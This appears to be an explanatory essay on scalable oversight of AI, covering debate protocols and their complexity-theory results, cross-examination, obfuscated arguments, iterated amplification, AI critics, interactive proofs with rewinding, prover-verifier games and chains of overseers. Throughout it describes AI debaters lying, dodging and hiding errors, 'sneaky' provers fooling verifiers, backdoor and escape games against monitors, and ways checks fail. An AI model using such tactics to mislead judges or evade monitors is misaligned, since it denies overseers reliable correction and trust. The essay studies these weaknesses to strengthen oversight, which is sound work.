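| 500,001 to 750,000 | 6,300,000 and 6,300,700 | 6,300,000 and 6,300,000 | the second half |

Alice can put the false $700 in either half or spread it over both, but her two figures must add up to the total she is defending, because the judge checks the addition. If that total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong too, so Bob always has a false claim to pick.

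After at most 20 halvings, one entry is left. Alice has to say that payment number 731,204 was $755, the judge looks it up and finds $55, and Bob wins. If Alice's total and all her sums had been correct, the entry would have matched the ledger no matter which halves Bob picked, and she would have won. If each addition takes five seconds, the judge's work takes less than two minutes, while adding up the whole ledger would take about 58 days without a break. Doubling the length of the ledger adds one round, so a trillion payments would need 40 rounds.

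The judge can learn about the total from a single entry because Bob led the judge to it. An entry picked at random would reveal almost nothing. If Alice had hidden the whole error in one payment, the judge would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it that way.

Bob therefore has to know which half is wrong at every round, not just that the total is wrong, and for that he needs the correct sums. If the error is in a single payment, one wrong choice loses him the debate, because Alice can then tell the truth about everything in the half he picked. If he guesses every time, his chance of reaching the error is again about one in a million. If he picks correctly 90% of the time, he reaches it in 12% of debates, and at 99% he reaches it in 82%. Errors that nobody can locate are a separate, large problem. The judge also needs a ledger that Alice cannot alter.

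Alice and Bob don't need 20 rounds if Alice writes out every intermediate step of the computation and Bob points to one that does not follow from the steps before it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse this version in *Debate is efficient with your time*. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob means, one for the output Alice claimed and two for the inputs. They also prove that if an answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, however clever the debaters are. These counts assume debaters of unlimited ability, and a person would need more than three bits of context to judge a step in an ordinary argument.

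### What a judge of limited ability can decide

Irving and colleagues describe the reach of debate in the terms of complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible. The judge can settle more kinds of question as the debate gets longer:

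| What the judge hears | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the judge's own calculation gives yes | P |
| One argument from Alice | some argument passes the judge's check | NP |
| Alice's argument and Bob's reply | Alice has an argument that passes whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | Alice has an opening that wins against every reply, given her best answers to each | PSPACE |

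Timetabling is a problem in NP: finding a timetable without clashes may be very hard, but anyone can check one that Alice supplies. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, nearly all computer scientists believe, much more, though no one has proved this. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Alice could not obviously settle that with a single document, because it would have to cover every possible reply. In a debate, Alice and Bob play the game and the judge counts the score.

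The proof works in much the same way. A standard theorem shows that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a chain of alternating choices: there is a first move such that, for every second move, there is a third move, and so on, with a quick test at the end that gives yes or no. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

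For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. She states the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, Bob disputes one, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

A judge can also get beyond NP without a second debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a judge who can ask a single untrusted expert random questions can settle any problem in PSPACE. This theorem, from 1992, requires a mathematically precise definition of the task. It is false when the standard of correctness is a person's judgement, which the debaters can consult but nobody can write down as a formula. Two competing experts can still make efficient checking possible in that case. This is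 a reason to have an opponent when, for example, the question is whether a contract is fair and the judge cannot define fairness mathematically.

### Why optimal play is a strong assumption

All of these results assume *optimal play*, in which both debaters find the best possible statement at every turn. The judge has little work because the debaters do the rest, and the theorem sets no limit on how much they must do. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. For primes below 2¹⁰⁰, that is about a million billion steps, which a large computer could manage. For primes below 2⁴⁰⁰, the number of steps has 61 digits, far beyond what any computer could do. The judge would still have only 400 additions to check, but Bob would have no way of knowing which half of the range Alice had miscounted.

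Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras make the same criticism of the 2018 result, that it allows debates the honest side could win only by searching through every possible solution. Later protocols let honest debaters with limited computing power win, but on narrower classes of question. The newest of these protocols is in Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical systems to answer everything in PSPACE. No real debater plays perfectly, so it matters whether debaters that play fairly well are also honest. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters will not deliberately mislead the judge, even if they sometimes miss arguments, but admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

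The two debaters also have to be about equally strong, or Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using two copies of one system mostly solves this, although speaking first or last may still be an advantage. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. If both debaters become honest, they might get so little practice at exposing lies that they lose the skill, and then one that starts lying again would win for a while.

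### When a win is evidence

When a claim survives a debate, the judge has reason to believe it if the opponent, Bob, could have refuted it had it been false and would have gained by doing so. Step 5 of the rules ensures that he would gain. It is harder to guarantee that he could refute a false claim, because he has to find the flaw and get the judge to see it.

If an opponent can discredit true claims as easily as false ones, the judge learns nothing from whether a claim survives, however capable and eager the opponent is. Irving and colleagues therefore base their whole proposal on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this premise as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

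It holds for the ledger, where Alice cannot make a correct entry look wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the similar example of solving a system of equations, where anyone can see who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. The paper contrasts this with questions such as which restaurant to visit or which of two immigration policies is better for society, where a compelling lie may win.

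When the premise holds, the judge can learn from what a debater chooses not to do. Irving and colleagues built a website on which two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye and it is actually brown, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can infer that the spot is green. Bob might instead say that the green is a blade of grass behind a dog, and Alice can reply that there would then be green just above or below it too. Irving and colleagues did not run a formal experiment, but they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully once people knew how to play.

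### The digit experiment of 2018

They did run a debate with machines, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six bright pixels chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image and each named a digit, only one of them correctly. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and could not fake them. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

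The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were chosen at random and 85.2% when the debaters chose them. Irving and colleagues made the test hard for the honest player by running the game against all nine possible lies for each image and counting the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

Much of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit at the start, which left the honest player only one alternative to rule out. When the liar could wait, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest player had nine alternatives to rule out, and its success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

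The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The natural way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to point to a dark gap where the 8 would have a stroke, but the players could reveal only bright pixels. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. If so, the failure was one of informability, because the honest player knew the decisive evidence but the rules gave it no way to show that evidence to the judge.

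This is a small demonstration. The judge lacked information rather than skill, and the debate involved no language. The players had no training in debate and chose each pixel by running 10,000 simulated continuations against the judge itself. This comes close to the optimal play that the theory assumes.

### Opponents who change what they mean

Debates in ordinary language worked less well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe experiments at OpenAI in which people argued about tricky physics problems before a judge who knew less physics. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. In free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably reach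 the right answer. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject.

They responded by making the debaters split the claim explicitly. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write a short argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is only about one challenged objection. The debate stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if no objection remains in dispute, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

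This made dodging harder, but a debater could still make an ambiguous claim. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits this into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second count, she says her range includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says her range starts after 5. Each reply sounds reasonable on its own, and the debate follows only one of them.

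Bob could explain the trick in this case. Tricks were much harder to explain in the physics debates, where "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean that of the ice alone or of the ice and the air inside it. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. Pointing this out took more words than the debaters had, and it often failed.

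Barnes and colleagues' remedy is a form of *cross-examination* that works only with AI systems. Bob questions a copy of Alice from just after she made the claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument he will attack, so it cannot tailor its answer. If the copy says that the range starts after 5, Bob attacks the claim that it contains two primes. If it says that 5 is included, he attacks the double counting. He can ask several times, and if the answers differ, he can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that Bob quotes.

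Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes. In one, Alice has a partner who leaves the room before the debate begins. The partner later reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner then reads both answers and tries to tell which is Alice's. If Alice has been changing her story, Bob's partner should find this easy. The team had not tested this version.

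In theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, whose solutions may themselves be exponentially long. The halving method struggles with these problems because Alice must describe the midpoint of a calculation, and the description may be too long for the judge to read. She can keep it vague and adjust it later. In cross-examination, a copy of Alice must answer questions about any detail, which commits her to a definite midpoint even though nobody reads all of it. The drawback is that each debater now gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its own earlier copies. Barnes and colleagues think this game may have no stable solution, which could make it hard to train debaters on.

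### Does catching one side in a lie show that the other is right?

When Bob proves that payment 731,204 was $55, Alice loses. But his own total might be just as wrong. Alice's total might even be right, if she overstated one half of the ledger by $700 and understated the other half by the same amount. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has objected that a judge should not side with one debater merely because the other told a lie. This matters a great deal early in training, when both debaters will constantly make false statements.

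He also argues that the judge's doubts would remove the incentive to split claims. At the end of the ledger debate, the judge has one verified entry and a list of sums from people with a stake in the result, which alone are no reason to believe any total. If the judge votes for whichever total seems more likely, Alice gains nothing by stating the sums of the halves and gives Bob something to attack, so she would do better to only repeat her total.

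The judge can decide the debate by a rule that both debaters know in advance, like the scoring in Go, instead of by opinion. Under this rule, Alice loses if she refuses to split her total or if the last entry does not match. She cannot lose if she states the true total and the true sums, but with a false total she loses to any opponent who knows the correct sums. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth, and a judge who knows that both sides are competent can believe a total that survives. The judge still has no reason to believe Bob's total just because he won. Bob would have to defend it in a second debate with the roles reversed.

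Barnes and colleagues defend their instructions in a similar way. They tell judges to assume that one debater is completely honest, so that proof of a lie counts in favour of the other side. That assumption is often false. But they argue that if honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time under it, honesty is the best strategy, and it doesn't matter how judges decide when both sides are lying. They concede that this may not be enough for training. A debater that tells five lies may do no better than one that tells ten, in which case training wouldn't reward gradual improvement.

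In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski finds it strange for a judge to accept claims about huge calculations as true until somebody disproves them. He prefers a judge who evaluates each statement on its merits, and he accepts that debate with such a judge might solve only problems in NP. In the discussion after the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, says the standard argument requires a way to split the question into steps that a person can check, given the answers to the steps below them. The debaters must be able to find all of those steps, and the judge must assume that they play optimally.

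Shah adds that if every argument, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game would distinguish an honest player from a dishonest one. Demski largely agrees. He hopes that true rebuttals will be easier to find during training, but he does not claim to know how to ensure this. So his objection ends up relying on the same premise as the original proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

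A more cautious judge can avoid part of the problem. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a judge who may stay at 50–50 even when one debater has clearly argued better, and who accepts an answer only after seeing fully satisfactory evidence for it. Such a judge never has to infer that Bob is right because Alice lied. Many debates would end without a decision, which Bowman is willing to accept if the decisions reached are reliable. But the judge has to be able to follow the whole case for an answer, and Bowman acknowledges that the method fails if even the simplest such case is too complex for any person. The 2018 proposal was meant for claims of that kind, where the judge sees one path and has to trust that the opponent examined the others.

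## What do the other recursive methods ask the judge to trust?

Debate is one kind of *recursive oversight*, a family of methods that repeatedly break a hard judgement into easier ones or use AI help to judge other AI outputs. In a debate, the judge can rely on the expert's opponent, but most of the other methods have no opponent, so the judge needs another reason to believe the expert.

### Answers built out of smaller answers

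In *iterated amplification*, a person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives each one to a copy of an AI assistant and combines the answers. The assistant then trains to predict the combined answer directly. This improves the assistant slightly, so the person can use it on harder questions in the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method.

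Suppose a town council wants to know whether its swimming pool will lose money next year. The assistant answers at random at first, so a person works out the simplest figures without its help, such as next year's energy bill, and the assistant learns to copy them. At the first level of amplification, the person works out what the pool will cost to run by asking copies of the assistant about each expense. They answer $280,000 for staff, $180,000 for energy and $90,000 for repairs. The person adds these up, and the assistant learns to answer "$550,000" in one step. It learns to answer "$500,000" for income in the same way. At the second level, the person gets these two totals from the assistant and concludes that the pool will lose $50,000.

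Suppose the copy that handled energy misread the bill as $108,000. The total cost becomes $478,000, and the pool appears to make $22,000. The person at the second level sees only two totals, neither of which looks odd, and subtracts them correctly. The mistake is hard to trace because the assistant now gives the total without working through the three costs. It will give the same wrong total to anyone who asks later about raising ticket prices. In a debate, an opponent who wanted to show that the pool loses money would have had a reason to find that energy bill.

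The risk grows with the number of answers at the bottom. If a question splits into three parts and each part splits into three again, there are nine. If all nine must be right and each is independently right 95% of the time, the top answer is right only 63% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three copies for each of the nine would raise this to 94% if the copies' errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be.

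Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The assistant learned almost as quickly as one that trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, so the tests don't show whether people can split real questions well.

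There is some reason to doubt this. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no state-of-the-art system trained by iterated amplification. They attribute this to the cost of having a person split up every task, and they expect that some tasks will be too complex for a person to split at all.

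### Assistants that help with the judging

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes *recursive reward modelling*, which relies on the idea that a person may find it easier to judge a piece of work than to plan how to produce it. A *reward model* learns to predict a person's ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward when an AI system trains. The person first rates a system on a task simple enough to judge unaided. Once trained, that system helps the person rate another system on a harder task, and so on.

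Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and the assistants learned them from ratings too. The judge sees the reports and perhaps a few pages of the book. She has reason to believe the novel is good because somebody could check each assistant's work at the previous step.

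This can go wrong even if every report is accurate. If nobody asks whether the plot is original, the writer can earn a high rating by copying a published book. Leike and colleagues therefore say that the list of things to assess must be exhaustive. They suggest having one system propose the list and another look for omissions. They leave open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next system. They argue that if the mistakes stay bounded, one can reason about the whole sequence as in mathematical induction, where each step is sound because the one before it was. The person also does a smaller share of the judging at each step.

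The best-studied assistant of this kind is the *critic*, an AI system that looks for faults in another system's answer and reports them to the judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a model's criticisms reported more faults, both minor and serious, in about the same time. Most of the faults they reported drew on the model's criticisms, and they edited only 15% of the criticisms they used. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT partly on programs in which people had deliberately planted bugs. It caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on a task. Some of the reviewers evidently lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

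A critic gives the judge a specific place to look. In the pool example it might say, "Check the energy bill", and anyone with the bill could then settle the matter. But critics also report faults that don't exist, as McAleese and colleagues found with theirs. A person working with their critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Invented faults matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic reports a serious fault in 90% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. It then objects to 90 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so only a quarter of its objections are justified. A judge who can check each objection wastes some time on the other three quarters. If she can't check them and trusts the critic, she rejects 270 correct answers. (Whether critics make a judge's final verdicts more accurate is a further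 question, which experiments in 2026 tested by having one model propose answers and another criticise them.)

### Random questions for a single expert

Under some conditions, a judge can test an expert herself without knowing the subject or trusting anyone's report. In the standard example, a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to her, and an expert claims that one is red and the other green. The judge puts the balls behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows them again and asks the expert whether she swapped them.

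If the balls differ in colour, the expert can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, the expert can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right each time and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right 20 times in a row. So after 20 correct answers, even a judge who initially gave the claim a one in a thousand chance of being true should consider it about a thousand times more likely to be true than false. She still can't see the difference and doesn't know which ball is red.

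Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*, with the judge as the *verifier* and the expert as the *prover*. The test works because the judge knows the right answer to each question and the expert can't see her coin. It shows only that the expert can tell the balls apart. If one ball had a scratch that the expert could see and the judge couldn't feel, two red balls would pass too.

Most real claims involve nothing that can be swapped. Someone who says a merger will be good for customers may answer follow-up questions fluently whether or not the claim is true, and the judge doesn't know the right answers in advance. The classical interactive proofs for PSPACE don't help, because they fail when the answer depends on human judgement or on looking things up in a large database.

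*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends them to some tasks of this kind. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method can cover all such tasks. An answer may depend on every one of a million human judgements being right, and the verifier would then have to check them all. The paper therefore looks mainly at *robust* tasks, in which the answer stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change.

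For example, suppose an AI system reads 10,000 customer complaints and reports that most are about late delivery, when only 4,000 are. To defend its claim, it has to label every complaint, and at least 1,001 of the labels must be false. If the judge reads 44 complaints chosen at random, she has a 99% chance of finding at least one false label. With a million complaints in the same proportions, she would still need to read only 44. But if exactly half the complaints are about late delivery, a single false label is enough to create a majority, and her sample would almost certainly miss it.

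The system has to fix its labels before it learns which ones she will check. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, as they would if the system sorted the complaints by product and then asked different questions about each. In one version of the protocol, the system first sends a *checksum*, a short summary computed from all its answers, so that it can't easily change them later. It also has to prove that its conclusion follows from the answers.

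Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They also have a protocol that needs only one query from the verifier when a database or other source of answers has a particular algebraic structure. These measures protect the judge against a system that misreports what people would say, but if people would misjudge the complaints, the protocol will confirm their mistake.

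The follow-up paper *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on being able to save and restore an AI system's state. The verifier asks one question, returns the system to the saved state and asks another. The system has no record of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. This resembles cross-examination in debate, but it doesn't require the assumption that one of two debaters is truthful. The method fails if the system can save information for itself somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

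Guan and colleagues tried this on artificial robust tasks that used up to 67 million judgements from a program that recognises handwritten digits. The verifier needed a median of about 76 of them. For tasks that used fewer than about seven million judgements, running the whole task would have been quicker than checking it. The digit program is very fast, though, so the number of judgements would matter much more with a human judge.

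### When a person has to do the checking

In these protocols the verifier is a program that doesn't make slips. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who carries out checks such as Freivalds' test or the random checks of a conference schedule. Their protocol keeps a score, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score, and a single failure ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim if the score reaches a preset threshold and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

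The amount that a pass adds depends on two numbers. One is q, the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly. The other is c, the least chance that the person does the check properly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the claim through, so

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

The score is divided by this bound. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the threshold must be 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. This guarantee holds whatever the AI system says and however it adapts to the questions. For a true claim to be accepted, the system must also give usable answers and the person must do every check properly.

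With Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If the person does each check properly 99% of the time, five passes are enough. A false product then gets through at most 3.3% of the time, and a true one is guaranteed to get through at least 95% of the time if the system always answers usefully. If she is only 90% reliable, she needs six passes, and the guarantee for a true product falls to 53%. With the same 90% reliability, she needs more than 300 passes for a schedule with a hundred requirements. She would almost certainly make mistakes in some of those checks, so the guarantee for a true schedule falls to almost zero.

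Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In an example with assumed workloads, Zhang and colleagues compare five Freivalds checks with multiplying the matrices out by hand. The full multiplication is exact, but the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so she could accept a false product up to 6.2% of the time. The five small checks lower that limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true product from 93.8% to 91.1%. She can also pursue whatever looks suspicious in the conversation, as long as she makes a random check instead with a fixed probability in each round.

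The weak point is c, which has to hold at every stage of every possible conversation, even if the AI system gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. An average success rate from a study of users wouldn't establish that, and nobody has tested whether people can do the proposed checks reliably.

The paper includes simulations in which a second language model plays the person but uses its own judgement instead of the prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its incorrect ones without revision. Acceptance was about 4.5 times as likely for a correct answer, so a judge who started at even odds would become about 82% confident that an accepted answer was correct. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it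 in 6% of runs, or 9% if Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model.

On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are harder, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the incorrect ones. That difference may be chance, but acceptance was no reason to believe an answer. GPT-5.5 answering questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same exam, where the acceptance rates were 74% for correct answers and 37% for incorrect ones. So acceptance by a verifier that judges for itself can be strong evidence on one set of questions and worthless on another, and a user who can't assess the answers may not know which kind of question she has.

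### Training an expert to be easy to check

Researchers have tried to train a check where no ready-made one exists. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *prover-verifier game*, which trains an expert and a weaker checker together. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, applied the game to language models that solve school maths problems. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that fooled it. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated.

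During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. This is evidence that solutions a weak model can check are also easier for people to check.

The same people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. So the clearer style helps a reader who knows that the helpful prover wrote the solution, and she has to trust the developer to tell her that. A reader who doesn't know which prover wrote it may be worse off than before. A trained verifier also has no known probability of catching a false claim, as Freivalds' test does. It can resist the sneaky provers it was trained against, but a stronger one may find a different weakness.

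### Chains of overseers

Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI systems through a chain of overseers. A trusted system oversees one that is slightly stronger, and if this works, the stronger system is trusted to oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points below the opponent has a chance of 1 in 11:

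chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. The overseers are a judge deciding a debate, players looking for a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, an auditor looking for a backdoor in a program, and a monitor trying to stop an AI system from escaping in a wargame. Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each role and fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with general ability. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

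For the whole chain to succeed, every step must succeed, because a system that got past its overseer can't be trusted to oversee the next one. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step. Splitting a large gap into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more places to fail. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of the same general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. The formula then gives these chances for the whole chain:

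| Number of steps | Final system 400 points above the first overseer | Final system 800 points above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

The best chain has two steps for the smaller gap and four for the larger one, but the four-step chain still succeeds only a third of the time. If overseers had no advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap would lower the chance of success. For example, one step across 400 points would succeed 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points would succeed only 6% of the time.

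With the lines fitted to the actual games, the estimated chance of success at a gap of 400 points was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the wargame. The estimate for debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer who plays at random almost never wins the other three games.

The slopes of the lines are more encouraging on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Stronger models were better judges there, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges. On BoolQ, another set of questions, neither role improved much with extra ability. In the backdoor game, the attacker gained more from extra ability than the auditor did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked.

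In these games, Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight, then used the results to calculate how chains of steps would perform. No model that had passed one test went on to oversee another. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but in a real chain an error at one step could make later errors more likely, or a later overseer could correct it.

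## What if the flaw cannot be found, or the truth cannot be argued?

An opponent, a critic or an overseer protects the judge only against errors it can find. In the ledger debate, Bob won because he knew in every round which half of the payments contained the false one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a person defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find. Researchers call such an argument an *obfuscated argument*.

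### An error that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that needs every step to be true, and exactly one step is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false because they can work out the answer another way, but neither knows which step is wrong. Bob has to name one step for the judge to check, and he names the false one 1 time in 100.

Alice therefore wins 99% of debates with this argument. With a flawless argument for a true conclusion, she would win all of them. A judge who starts at even odds and sees the argument survive should move from 50% to only 50.25%, and a training run would reward the false argument almost as well as the true one. Letting Bob repeatedly halve the argument doesn't help, because he has to guess which half contains the error each time. The judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps for a 95% chance of finding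 the error.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody has a practical way to find its factors. If Alice claims that it is prime, she can split her claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one part is false. If he could reliably say which, he could repeat the process until he had factored the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factors are so hard to find that failing to find one proves little.

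The arguments in the researchers' trials were harder to dismiss. The researchers had already changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or changing what they meant. People then debated physics problems involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. A debater with a wrong answer could pick a related claim that was about 50% likely to be true, argue that it was true and that it implied the answer, and then defend both points in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater was either defending something true or had assumed so many false things that the answer followed easily.

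A version in formal logic shows how the error becomes hard to find. Alice wants to prove a false claim F. She picks a claim A that neither debater can settle, such as that a certain coin landed heads, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an if-claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the coin landed heads, "if A, then F" is false, and if it landed tails, "A" is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and Bob can't tell which. Alice can split both assertions again, using a new unknown claim for each. Every round doubles the number of assertions but leaves only one false, so after seven rounds 127 of the 128 assertions are true.

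As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build this kind of argument for every physics question they used. But they give examples rather than success rates, and they told a reader that they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

### Why distrusting long arguments does not help

A judge who rejects every long argument in which one mistake would be fatal may reject honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument for each of two of the physics questions, and each already had around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. Even that may not be enough, because a judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and treats the doubts as independent, will put the chance that they are all true at 37%.

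A debate about a sound argument looks almost identical to the judge as a debate about an obfuscated one. In both, one debater says that the argument is sound, and the other, Bob, says that it contains a mistake but can't say where. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is sound, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated. If half of 1,000 such arguments are sound, the judge will be wrong about 500 conclusions whether she accepts them all or rejects them all. Rewarding Bob for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere also gives him a reply he can use against any long argument.

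A reader of the essay suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reason might be hard to prove to a novice. For example, the debater might have solved many physics problems and feel that this approach would get messy. The judge also can't assume that an argument is obfuscated just because it differs from how the debater reached the answer, because an honest expert who used a shortcut may also have to construct a longer argument for the judge.

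Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong. In complexity theory terms, debaters with realistic computing power would let the judge settle only problems in the class MA, which is like NP except that the judge's check can use random choices. This is far short of PSPACE, the class for perfect debaters. Barnes and Christiano also expect the problem to affect iterated amplification, where a person may split a question into parts that the assistant cannot answer.

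### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with obfuscation by dropping the repeated splitting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate *doubly efficient* if the honest debater and the judge can both do their parts with limited computing power. Their basic procedure is the shorter version of the ledger debate, in which Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that one.

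Bob can find an error because every step is small enough for him to redo. In the 100-step example, he checks all 100 steps himself and brings only the false one to the judge. This also means Alice can't claim in a single step that RSA-2048 has no factor below X. She has to show the work, which takes more divisions than she can write out.

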